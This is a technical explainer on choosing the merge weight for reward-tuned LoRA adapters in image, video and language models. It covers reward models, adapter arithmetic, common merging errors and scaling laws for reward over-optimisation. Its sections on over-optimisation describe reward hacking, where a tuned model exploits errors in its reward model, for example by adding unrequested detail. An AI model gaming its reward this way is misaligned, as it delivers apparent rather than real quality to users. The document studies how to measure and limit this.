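# Choosing the merge weight for a reward-tuned adapter

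## Reward models, adapters and the merge weight

The merge weight is a number that sets how strongly an adapter, a small trained add-on, changes its generative model. It matters most for adapters trained to produce images, video or text that people like more. This training aims to raise a score that only approximates what people like, and it can go too far. Lowering the weight afterwards undoes part of the change without new training.

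### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, which should be higher for outputs that people prefer. It learns this from human judgements, usually comparisons: a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for language models. The probability that a judge prefers output i to output j depends only on the difference between their scores r:

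P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

A one-point lead thus means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one wherever the model ranked the pair wrongly or by too small a margin. Because only differences count, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a raw reward of 22 means little without the untuned model's score for comparison.

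Two reward models for images recur in the literature. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built PickScore from the choices of people who used their web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie; a new image then replaces the loser and the comparison repeats. From 583,747 such choices they fine-tuned CLIP, a network that maps texts and images to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. PickScore is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a learned scale. It predicted 70.5 per cent of unseen choices, against 68.0 per cent for human experts and 56.8 per cent for random guessing. (The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the user had had in mind.)

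Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, instead hired 57 contractors and gathered 798,090 choices between images, which included real photographs and the output of nine generators. Their reward model, HPSv2, is again a fine-tuned CLIP. It agrees with 83.3 per cent of the choices in its own test set, but this figure is probably too high, because Wu and colleagues also tuned their training settings on that set. *ImageReward* (2023) is another image reward model, trained on 136,892 compared pairs. HPSv2 agrees with 65.7 per cent of the choices in ImageReward's test set.

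Part of the shortfall comes from differences in taste. Two annotators agreed on only 78.1 per cent of HPSv2's test comparisons, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personalised rewards for 631 Pick-a-Pic users instead of one average reward. Another part is systematic. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours a more attractive image than plain CLIP does, at times at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt. This bias does little harm when the score only ranks finished images, but it becomes a problem once a generator trains against the score.

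### How the base models generate

The base model is the generative model before reward tuning. If it is a diffusion model, its network has been trained to predict the random noise mixed into real images. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it. The network also receives the prompt at every step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) used 50 sampling steps with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer image and video generators such as FLUX.1 and HunyuanVideo are flow-based. Their networks predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards an image, and the sampler follows it step by step.

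A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Without further training, the model only continues text. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders and calendar facts. A model that has had preference tuning and related training answers in two sentences and stops.

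In both cases the output is partly random, because of the starting noise or the sampled tokens, so a model defines a distribution of outputs for each prompt. Preference tuning shifts that distribution.

### The LoRA adapter

Retraining every parameter of a large model is expensive, and each retrained copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the model and learn only a compact correction to some of its weight matrices. Let W0 be one frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. The adapter adds two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer computes

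h = W0 x + (alpha/r) BA x

The product BA has the same shape as W0 but far fewer trainable parameters. The largest matrices that Hu and colleagues discuss are in GPT-3 and have a width of 12,288. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction BA is initially zero and training begins from the base model.

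The developer picks the fixed scale factor alpha/r before training. Hu and colleagues introduced it so that they could change the rank without retuning everything else, and they observed that adjusting alpha acts much like adjusting the learning rate. An adapter normally contains a separate pair of B and A for each of many matrices. After training, the developer can add the correction to W0 once and store the sum, so the merged model runs at the same speed as the base model.

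### Three ways to tune the adapter

When the reward model is a neural network, the most direct way to raise its score is to differentiate it. Clark and colleagues generate an image, score it, and pass the gradient of the score back through the sampling steps into the adapter's B and A matrices. Passing it through only the final step worked better than passing it through all 50, apparently because the gradients explode over many steps. Their best variant also uses extra noised copies of the image to steady the gradient estimate. It raised the average HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2695 to 0.3536, while the 50-step version reached 0.3033.

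Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradient. The model being trained produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models the standard algorithm has been PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update may go. A later, related algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of outputs for one prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. In *MapReduce LoRA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train adapters for image and video generators, and PPO to train them for the language model Llama-2 7B. PickScore was one of their image rewards. Reinforcement learning is less efficient than training with the reward model's gradient. Clark and colleagues report that, on a simple aesthetic score, their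 gradient method learned more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models.

Direct training on preference pairs doesn't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, adjusts the generator to favour the chosen output in each pair over the rejected one. There is no separate score to monitor during training, but the adapter still learns from the same imperfect human choices. Here, "reward-tuned adapter" means an adapter produced by any of the three methods.

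### The merge weight

The merge weight w multiplies the whole learned correction, in every matrix the adapter touches:

W(w) = W0 + w (alpha/r) BA

The merged model is the base model at w = 0 and the trained model at w = 1. Values in between interpolate linearly between the two sets of weights, so w = 0.5 applies half of the weight change. This need not produce half of the change in the pictures, because the network is not linear. Values above 1 continue along the same line past the trained model, to weights that were neither reached nor scored during training.

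Both w and alpha/r multiply the product BA, so they could be combined into a single factor. But alpha/r is applied throughout training, so the learned sizes of B and A depend on it. The merge weight w is applied only after training, and nothing in the adapter depends on it. Papers add to the confusion by writing alpha for both. Clark and colleagues, for instance, call the merge weight alpha and suggest that users could adjust it to control the strength of the tuning.

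The formula does not require an adapter. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned all the parameters of a base model, turning each matrix W0 into a new matrix W1. Hu and colleagues write such full fine-tuning as the original parameters plus a learned difference. With that difference in place of the adapter's correction, the formula becomes

W(w) = W0 + w (W1 − W0) = (1 − w) W0 + w W1

which is an ordinary weighted average of two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model. What follows about adapters can therefore be tried on fully fine-tuned models too, provided that both checkpoints are at hand and one of them was the starting point for the other.

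### Distance from the base model, and going too far

To say how far tuning has moved a model, researchers mostly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far the tuned model's output distribution π lies from the base model's distribution π0:

KL(π ‖ π0) = average of log( π(y) / π0(y) ) over outputs y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. If the base model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and the tuned model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and at 99 per cent it is 0.64. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. For diffusion models, Clark and colleagues compute such a penalty as the squared difference between the tuned and base models' noise predictions.

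Over-optimisation is the state in which the training reward, the score that the adapter was trained to raise, still climbs while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let one large "gold" reward model stand in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons; smaller reward models learned from most of these labels; and the language model then trained against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With d for the square root of the divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

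gold score = d (a − b log d)

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. In practice nobody knows a and b in advance, because estimating them requires the missing gold score. More comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO-type training, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, so training without a reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so ten times the data adds at most about 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues moved along their curve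 by training for longer or by picking the best of more samples, never by scaling an adapter. Their result is a good reason to look for a best weight below 1, but separate evidence is needed to show whether scaling an adapter traces a similar curve.

Reward hacking is how this damage happens. The model raises the training reward by exploiting errors in that reward instead of improving the output. Some papers, including one by Aouad and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. Preference scores tend to favor rich detail, which people usually want. But after Clark and colleagues tuned a model on such scores, it sometimes produced elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

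### Why the training reward cannot set the weight

Adjusting the merge weight is a simple remedy because it requires no further training. Trying a new value only means generating and judging some outputs. A KL penalty has to be chosen before training, so each new strength requires another run. Clark and colleagues had to train a separate model for each strength they tried.

The training reward is a poor guide to choosing the merge weight. Training pushed that score upwards, so it will tend to favour weights nearer the trained model whether or not the gains are real, and a reward model's own scores cannot reveal its errors. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.084. When they trained the same base model on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, about a fifth as much. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between two sets of human preferences, but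 some of it is presumably gain that appears only in the score of the reward model used for training. Separating the two requires held-out evaluation, which uses prompts and human judges or other reward models that played no part in training the adapter.

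## Merging the adapter at a chosen weight

Comparing merge weights on held-out data is only useful if each tested model contains the intended fraction of the update. Several common mistakes change that fraction without producing an error message. To avoid them, the developer matches the adapter to its exact base model, reads the adapter's rank and alpha, computes the update, multiplies it by the merge weight w, adds it to the base weights, then saves and tests the merged model.

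### Finding the right base model

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the developer adds it to a different set, the result no longer lies on the line between the base model and the trained model, so w no longer specifies a position between them.

Alibaba PAI, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has published reward-tuned adapters for several video generators. Its *CogVideoX-Fun-V1.1-Reward-LoRAs* contains four files, one for each combination of two base models (with 2 and 5 billion parameters) and two reward models. Merging an adapter into a base model of the wrong size would probably cause an error, because the matrices have different shapes.

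Confusing two related models of the same size is harder to notice. These models presumably share most of their matrix shapes, so a merge into the wrong one could run without an error. The table in Alibaba-PAI's *Wan2.2-Fun-Reward-LoRAs* gives the base model as Wan2.2-Fun-A14B-InP, while the "model tree" entry on the same page gives Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. The family tree published by DiffSynth-Studio, a toolkit for image and video generation, shows the first as a descendant of the second, alongside sister models for control signals and camera movement, so the table is the one to follow.

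Some training methods also alter the base weights before training starts. LoRA-GA, for example, subtracts a low-rank matrix from them, according to the LoRA guide for PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and applying adapters. Removing such an adapter's correction leaves the altered base weights instead of the original ones. The safe course is to subtract the original weights from the finished model's weights and scale that difference, as one would for a fully fine-tuned model.

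### Reading the rank and alpha

The update is (alpha/r) BA, so the developer needs to know both alpha and the rank r. Alibaba PAI gives a rank of 128 and an alpha of 64 for its Wan2.2 adapters, which makes alpha/r 0.5. PEFT lets a developer set different ranks and alphas for different layers, in which case each matrix needs its own factor. It also offers rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides alpha by the square root of the rank. With Alibaba PAI's numbers, that would give 5.66 instead of 0.5, so the developer needs to check the adapter's configuration file before calculating the update.

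If an adapter file does not contain alpha, some loading scripts set alpha equal to the rank. The factor is then 1, so they would apply an adapter like Alibaba PAI's at double strength.

During training, alpha does more than set the strength. Hu and colleagues had observed that changing it acts much like changing the learning rate, but *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports a difference. When one training step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the weights change by

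(alpha/r)(B ΔA + ΔB A) + (alpha/r) ΔB ΔA

The first part follows the training signal, while the second is a by-product of changing two multiplied matrices at once and may not help. With the usual optimisers, ΔA and ΔB grow in proportion to the learning rate, so a higher learning rate increases the second part faster than the first, whereas a higher alpha increases both equally. In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3 models, raising alpha lowered the loss further than raising the learning rate could. Two adapters trained with different alphas may therefore have learned different things, and no choice of w after training will make them equal.

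After training, changing the recorded alpha from 64 to 44.8 would have the same effect as setting w to 0.7. Changing w and leaving alpha fixed is better, because w = 1 then always means the model as trained.

### Computing the merged matrix

In a two-by-two example of the arithmetic, W0 is the identity matrix. The adapter has rank 1, with B the column (2, 1) and A the row (1, −1). alpha/r is 0.5 and the chosen w is 0.7.

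- BA has the rows (2, −2) and (1, −1).
- Multiplying by alpha/r gives the full update, (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5).
- Multiplying by w gives (0.7, −0.7) and (0.35, −0.35).
- Adding W0 gives the merged matrix, (1.7, −0.7) and (0.35, 0.65).

A real merge repeats this for every matrix the adapter covers. The adapter file can also contain biases and whole modules, which PEFT can train alongside the two thin matrices. A multiplier on the LoRA update leaves those at full strength.

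The weight must multiply the product BA only once. If a script multiplies both B and A by 0.7, it multiplies the product by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the merged matrix has the rows (1.49, −0.49) and (0.245, 0.755). The model then contains 49 per cent of the update instead of the intended 70 per cent. With an intended weight of 0.5, it would contain only 25 per cent. Scaling only one of the two matrices, or multiplying each by the square root of w, avoids the error.

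This mistake is easy to make with tools that treat an adapter as a single set of parameters. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the guide to another adapter library, defines linear merging as a weighted sum of all the adapters' parameters. Applying that definition directly to B and A multiplies their product by the square of the weight. The guide covers LoRA in a separate section.

### Merging permanently or scaling at run time

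The developer can store the merged matrix, or keep the adapter separate and compute each layer's output as

h = W0 x + w (alpha/r) B(Ax)

Merging the adapter at weight w is mathematically the same as keeping it separate and applying it at that weight. The merged model is faster because it skips the extra multiplications, but every new value of w needs a new merge. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 billion parameters takes about 10 GB, so saving merged copies at ten weights would take about 100 GB. Alibaba PAI's adapter for its CogVideoX-Fun model of that size takes 1.01 GB, and one copy works at every weight. The adapter should therefore stay separate during a sweep (a series of tests at different weights). The developer can merge it permanently after choosing the weight.

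Two of Hugging Face's libraries support both routes. PEFT works with language models and others, and Diffusers with image and video generators.

| Task | PEFT | Diffusers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the adapter at run time | `rescale_adapter_scale` | `set_adapters` with `adapter_weights` |
| Merge, keeping the option to undo it | `merge_adapter` | `fuse_lora` |
| Undo the merge | `unmerge_adapter` | `unfuse_lora` |
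| Merge permanently | `merge_and_unload` | `fuse_lora`, then `unload_lora_weights` |
| Switch the adapter off | `disable_adapter_layers` | `disable_lora` |

In PEFT, `rescale_adapter_scale` multiplies the adapter's existing scale, alpha/r, by a chosen number while a block of code runs, then restores it. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* describes this, for multipliers between 0 and 1, as strictly equivalent to WiSE-FT, an earlier method that averages the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The page also warns that on Apple's graphics hardware, users have had to add a short pause for the old scale to be fully restored. Without that pause, a sweep over several merge weights could attribute a result to the wrong weight.

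PEFT's merge functions, as described in Hugging Face's *Tuners*, have no argument for w, so the developer has to set the scale first. Calling `merge_and_unload` inside the rescaling block should merge the adapter at that scale. The function returns the merged model instead of changing the old one in place, so a script that discards the returned value keeps using the unmerged model.

Diffusers lets users set the weight in two places. An example in Hugging Face's Diffusers guide to LoRA sets an adapter to 0.7 with `set_adapters`, then merges it with a `lora_scale` of 1.0. The two numbers multiply, so entering 0.7 in both places squares the weight and applies only 0.49 of the update. After the merge, passing a new scale to the pipeline has no effect. The user must first undo the merge, which works only if the pipeline contains a single merged adapter; otherwise the user has to reload the whole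 model. Hugging Face's reference for Diffusers 0.38 still marks merging and unmerging as experimental.

### Wrong factors and repeated merges

Leaving out alpha/r, or applying it twice, changes the adapter's strength by a constant factor. Whether the result is too strong or too weak depends on the adapter. Alibaba PAI's adapters have an alpha/r of 0.5, so omitting it turns an intended weight of 0.7 into an effective 1.4, and applying it twice gives 0.35. verl-omni's *DiffusionNFT Trainer*, which documents reward training for image generators, uses a rank of 64 and an alpha of 128. Its alpha/r is 2, so omitting it gives 0.35 and applying it twice gives 1.4.

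The alpha/r factor usually gets applied twice when someone includes it in the computed update and then passes that update to a tool that multiplies by alpha/r again. Confusing setting names add to the risk. LightX2V's *LoRA Model Deployment and Related Tools* describes a merging script that calls its strength setting `--alpha` and gives 1.0 as the example value. A user who entered the adapter's own alpha of 64 there would apply 64 times the intended update.

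Merging the same adapter twice adds the update twice, which can happen when a script starts from a saved model that already contains the adapter. Two merges at 0.7 give a total weight of 1.4, well above the 1.0 that reproduces the trained model. In the two-by-two example, the result has the rows (2.4, −1.4) and (0.7, 0.3), the same matrix that one merge without alpha/r would give. Nobody can tell from the model's weights alone which mistake occurred, so it is safer to keep an untouched copy of the base model and start every merge from it.

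The plain sum also fails for DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns a separate length for each row of the merged matrix. PyTorch's published merging code adds the update and then rescales each row to its learned length. Multiplying the update by 0.7 before that step does not give a model 70 per cent of the way from the base to the trained one, because even at w = 0 the rows would still have their trained lengths.

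### Rounding, quantised models and distilled models

Storing the merged weights in low precision can erase part of the update. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose a base weight is near 0.02 and the full update would add 0.00008. At w = 1, the sum rounds up to the next available value. At w = 0.7, the update adds only 0.000056, and the sum rounds back to the old weight, as if w were 0. An 8-bit floating-point format with three fraction bits, such as the one in the example below, has gaps about 16 times as wide there.

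Quantised models, whose weights have been compressed to 8 bits or fewer, are therefore poor targets for a merge. It is better to merge at high precision and quantise afterwards, and LightX2V's merging script is designed for this. In one of its three memory-saving modes, the example code in Alibaba PAI's *EasyAnimateV5-12b-zh-InP-Reward-LoRAs* instead loads the video network in an 8-bit format and then merges the adapter. A weight chosen in that mode may not suit the 16-bit version. Keeping the adapter separate avoids rounding the sum, but the quantised base model still differs from the one the adapter was trained on.

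Distillation trains a model to produce its output in fewer steps, which changes the model's parameters. A reward-tuned adapter from the original model may still improve the distilled one, but this isn't guaranteed, and a merge weight that works well for one model may not work well for the other. Some developers ship the distillation itself as an adapter. vLLM, a system for serving models, merges these distillation adapters once at the start but lets users set the scale of ordinary adapters for each request. Using both kinds together means combining several adapters, which adds further complications.

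### Alibaba PAI's adapters and the weight of 0.7

Alibaba PAI made its adapters by passing the reward model's gradient back into the video generator, the approach of Clark and colleagues. The reward models were HPS v2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) and MPS, another image preference model. The adapters for EasyAnimateV5 and Wan2.2 have rank 128 and alpha 64. The example code loads the base model and merges the adapter into it at a weight of 0.7. Alibaba PAI also used 0.7 for all the EasyAnimateV5 sample videos.

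The EasyAnimateV5 page's only support for 0.7 is a set of videos comparing the base model with the tuned ones, for four prompts at each of two model sizes. It includes no other weights, scores or human ratings. The videos can show that the adapter has an effect at 0.7, but not that 0.7 is better than 0.5 or 0.9. The number may be a convention. Hugging Face also uses 0.7 in its Diffusers examples for adapters that imitate pixel art and furniture instructions.

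For Wan2.2, Alibaba PAI made the sample videos at 0.5 and gave no reason for the change. Wan2.2 also needs two weights because it consists of two networks, each with its own adapter. One network handles the early steps of generation, when the video is still mostly noise, and the other handles the later steps. Alibaba's *Reward Feedback Learning (Reward FL)*, the manual for a related training tool, describes a setting for the range of noise levels when a model contains several networks. In Alibaba PAI's generation script, `lora_path` and `lora_weight` apply to the low-noise network, while `lora_high_path` and `lora_high_weight` apply to the high-noise one. If only the first pair is set, the early steps run without their reward adapter.

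In two of the four rows in the list of Wan2.2 files, the reward-model column contradicts both the file name and the description. The file names are probably right. *Wan2.2-Fun-Reward-LoRAs 昇腾 NPU 适配验证报告*, JeffDing's report on running the adapters on Huawei's Ascend chips, lists the same files with reward models that match their names. For the low-noise network, Alibaba PAI recommends the HPS v2.1 adapter because the MPS one learned much more slowly and may give unsatisfactory results.

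### Why equal weights are not equal doses

A weight of 0.7 means 70 per cent of whatever one particular adapter learned. Another adapter may have learned a much larger change. One way to compare them is to divide the size of the full update by the size of the base matrix:

relative size = (alpha/r) ‖BA‖ / ‖W0‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the two-by-two example, the ratio is 1.58 / 1.41, or about 1.12, far larger than one would expect in a real model. For large matrices, ‖BA‖² is easier to compute as the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), because BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r-by-r.

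Suppose two adapters' updates have relative sizes of 0.02 and 0.05. At w = 0.7 they change the weights by 1.4 and 3.5 per cent. The second adapter would need a weight of 0.28 to match the first. Even then the outputs could change by different amounts, because some directions in the weights affect them more than others. The ratio is a reasonable way to choose the range of a first sweep, but it can't replace looking at outputs.

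Updates differ in size partly because they usually grow as training continues. Alibaba PAI trained its EasyAnimateV5 adapters for between 2,000 and 3,500 steps. For Wan2.2, it trained the high-noise HPS v2.1 adapter for 5,000 steps and the low-noise one for 2,700, yet the sample videos use a merge weight of 0.5 for both. Longer training also changes what the adapter learns. Alibaba PAI found that after a certain point the reward kept rising, partly through artefacts in the background, but the videos did not improve. It also found that the image reward models reduced motion. Adapters from before and after that point could therefore give quite different videos when merged at the same weight of 0.5.

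The full product (alpha/r)BA gives the size of the update, so comparing alpha/r alone is not enough either. The ratio is four times as large in verl-omni's example as in Alibaba PAI's adapters, but B and A adjust to it during training.

### Tests before the sweep

Three tests catch most of these errors, as long as the prompt, random seed, number of steps and number format stay the same throughout.

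At w = 0, the outputs must match those of a fresh copy of the base model. Comparing them with an already merged model whose adapter is switched off is not enough, because that model's base weights may include an earlier update. The outputs can also differ if the biases were retrained, the adapter uses DoRA, or the training method changed the base weights.

At w = 1, the outputs must match those of the model as trained. The best reference is a set of samples saved by the training program. If the reference comes from the same loading script as the merged model, a wrong alpha/r will affect both and the test will pass. Rounding can make the merged and separate versions differ slightly, so a small tolerance is reasonable. For comparison, JeffDing found differences of less than 1 per cent between the Ascend chips and ordinary processors when checking Alibaba PAI's adapters. PEFT's `safe_merge`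 and Diffusers' `safe_fusing` options check a merge for invalid numbers, but both are off by default.

The squared-weight error passes both tests, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. It takes a third test at an intermediate weight. For one matrix, the developer computes

‖W(w) − W0‖ / ‖W(1) − W0‖

and checks that the result is w. At 0.7 a correct merge gives 0.7, apart from rounding, and the faulty one gives 0.49. For Wan2.2 this test should cover one matrix in each of the two networks, since a correct weight in one says nothing about the other.

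## How outputs change as the weight rises

Near w = 0, an adapter changes the average reward in proportion to w and increases the KL divergence in proportion to w². These approximations become less accurate as w rises, and they cannot be used to find where quality peaks. Evidence about the peak comes from experiments, most of which varied the amount of training or selection instead of the merge weight.

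### Small weights

Take one prompt, and write π_w(y) for the probability that the model merged at weight w produces the output y. For small w,

log π_w(y) ≈ log π0(y) + w s(y)

where s(y) is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as w leaves zero. Outputs with a positive s become more likely, and outputs with a negative s become less likely. The probabilities must still add up to one, which forces the average of s over the base model's outputs to be zero.

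With r(y) for the reward of y, the average reward changes by

reward gain ≈ w × average of r(y) s(y)

again over the base model's outputs. The KL divergence has no term proportional to w. It is zero at w = 0 and can never be negative, so its curve must be flat at that point, and a smooth curve that starts flat at its minimum normally begins as a parabola:

KL ≈ ½ w² × average of s(y)²

Doubling a small weight therefore doubles the reward gain and quadruples the divergence. Solving the KL formula for w and putting the result into the reward formula gives

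reward gain ≈ ρ σ √(2 KL)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the base model's outputs, and ρ is the correlation between r and s. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the gain near the base model is at most about σ√(2 KL). Aouad and colleagues prove that the same bound holds at every distance from the base model in a simplified setting where rewards are normally distributed and the base model's choice of output does not depend on reward.

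On the yes-or-no question, the base model answers "yes" half the time, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The adapter adds 2.20w to the log-odds of "yes", so at w = 1 the model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time.

| w | Chance of "yes" | Reward gain | KL (nats) | Gain divided by √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.608 | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.70 |
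| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.66 |

The rule is almost exact between w = 0.1 and w = 0.2. From w = 0.1 to w = 1, the gain increases by a factor of about 7, instead of the 10 that a straight line would give, and the divergence increases by a factor of 61 instead of 100. The last column still changes very little, so in this example the square-root relation holds approximately even where the two approximations behind it are no longer accurate.

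Nobody can exactly compute the KL divergence between a tuned diffusion model and its base model. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) replace it with an upper bound that sums the squared differences between the two models' noise predictions over all sampling steps. At a small weight, each prediction shifts roughly in proportion to w, so this bound also grows with w².

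The rule applies to any score, including one from a held-out judge; only σ and ρ differ. Training favoured outputs that the training reward scores highly, so ρ should be clearly positive for that reward. For true quality, ρ is probably smaller and could be negative. In both cases, the curve starts as a straight line in w. A sweep over small weights can show whether quality rises or falls at first, but finding a peak requires weights large enough for the curve to bend.

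### The square-root pattern during training

Training also moves a model away from its starting point, and researchers have seen a similar pattern. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the training reward eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, both under reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of several samples. They note that other researchers reported in 2022 that the curves for reinforcement learning were approximately linear.

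The match with the small-weight rule is less close than it appears. Under the rule, the curve should be straight close to the base model, but Gao and colleagues saw a bend there and a straighter stretch further out. They never found a satisfactory formula for the training reward, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n sampling results poorly.

Their distance measurements are more helpful. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training that moved the weights in one direction at a steady speed would produce this pattern, with the step count in the role of w. This suggests that early training resembles moving in a straight line from the base model, though real training runs also change direction.

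### Two curves for the true reward

The gold score, the stand-in for human judgement in these experiments, followed a different formula for each way of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to a prompt and the reward model's score decides which one to keep. The model's weights stay the same, and the KL divergence depends only on n: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d once more for the square root of the divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was d (a − b log d). For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues instead fitted

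gold score = d (a − b d)

with its own values of a and b. This curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats, and it predicted the new scores well. The logarithmic curve's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which contradicts the small-weight rule, and Gao and colleagues accept that the curve probably fails there. They also tried log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated much worse. For small merge weights, the parabola is the better guide because it starts as a straight line in d.

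Why should the true reward fall at all? Random errors in the reward model aren't enough. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a higher score then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the rise in the score:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Optimisation also leads to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to this. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In their fits, larger reward models had a smaller b and therefore a later peak.

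The best merge weight w can be below 1 only if errors get worse with distance from the base model. If noise were the only problem, lowering w would just give up real improvement.

### Later tests of the curves

For DPO-type training, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared the logarithmic formula with two parabolas. A parabola in d fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula, while a parabola in the KL divergence had twice the typical error. These results favour √KL as the measure of distance but don't settle the exact shape of the curve.

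Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment in 2026. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied preference comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each small reward model, the researchers tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. These peaks rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart on that model.

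They repeated the test with exponential tilting, and the peaks followed the same law. Tilting multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(β × reward score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Raising β from zero moves the distribution steadily away from the base model. Merging at a small weight does nearly the same thing, with w s(y) in the exponent, so tilting resembles a merge-weight sweep more closely than best-of-n sampling does.

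Aouad and colleagues reweighted fixed sets of 8,192 answers rather than training a generator, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Their fits model how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data, but do not test the shape of the curve on either side of the peak.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Let a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n curve, and suppose that scaling the adapter gives d = 3w, which puts the trained model 9 nats from the base model. The true gain is then

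3w − 0.25 (3w)² = 3w − 2.25w²

The quadratic gain curve has a slope of 3 − 4.5w, so it peaks at w = 0.67. The gain is 1.0 at the peak and falls to 0.75 at w = 1. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a logarithmic curve that peaks at the same weight and height (a = 0.847, b = 0.5).

| w | KL (nats) | True gain, parabola | True gain, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
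| 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.67 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 9.0 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 1.33 | 16.0 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The harm from an excessive weight depends on the shape of the curve. The trained model loses a quarter of the best available gain if the curve is a parabola, and about a tenth if it is logarithmic. A small evaluation might not detect the smaller loss.

On both curves, a small error in w reduces the gain only slightly. For the parabola, the fraction of the peak gain lost is the square of the relative error in w. A weight 25 per cent too high or too low loses about 6 per cent of the gain, so a developer doesn't need a very fine grid of weights.

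The result also depends on how far training went. If the developer had stopped at half the distance, so that d = 1.5w, the same curve would give 0.94 at w = 1 and peak at w = 1.33, past the trained model. Two adapters trained against the same reward model can therefore have best weights on opposite sides of 1.

### Can the curves describe a merge weight?

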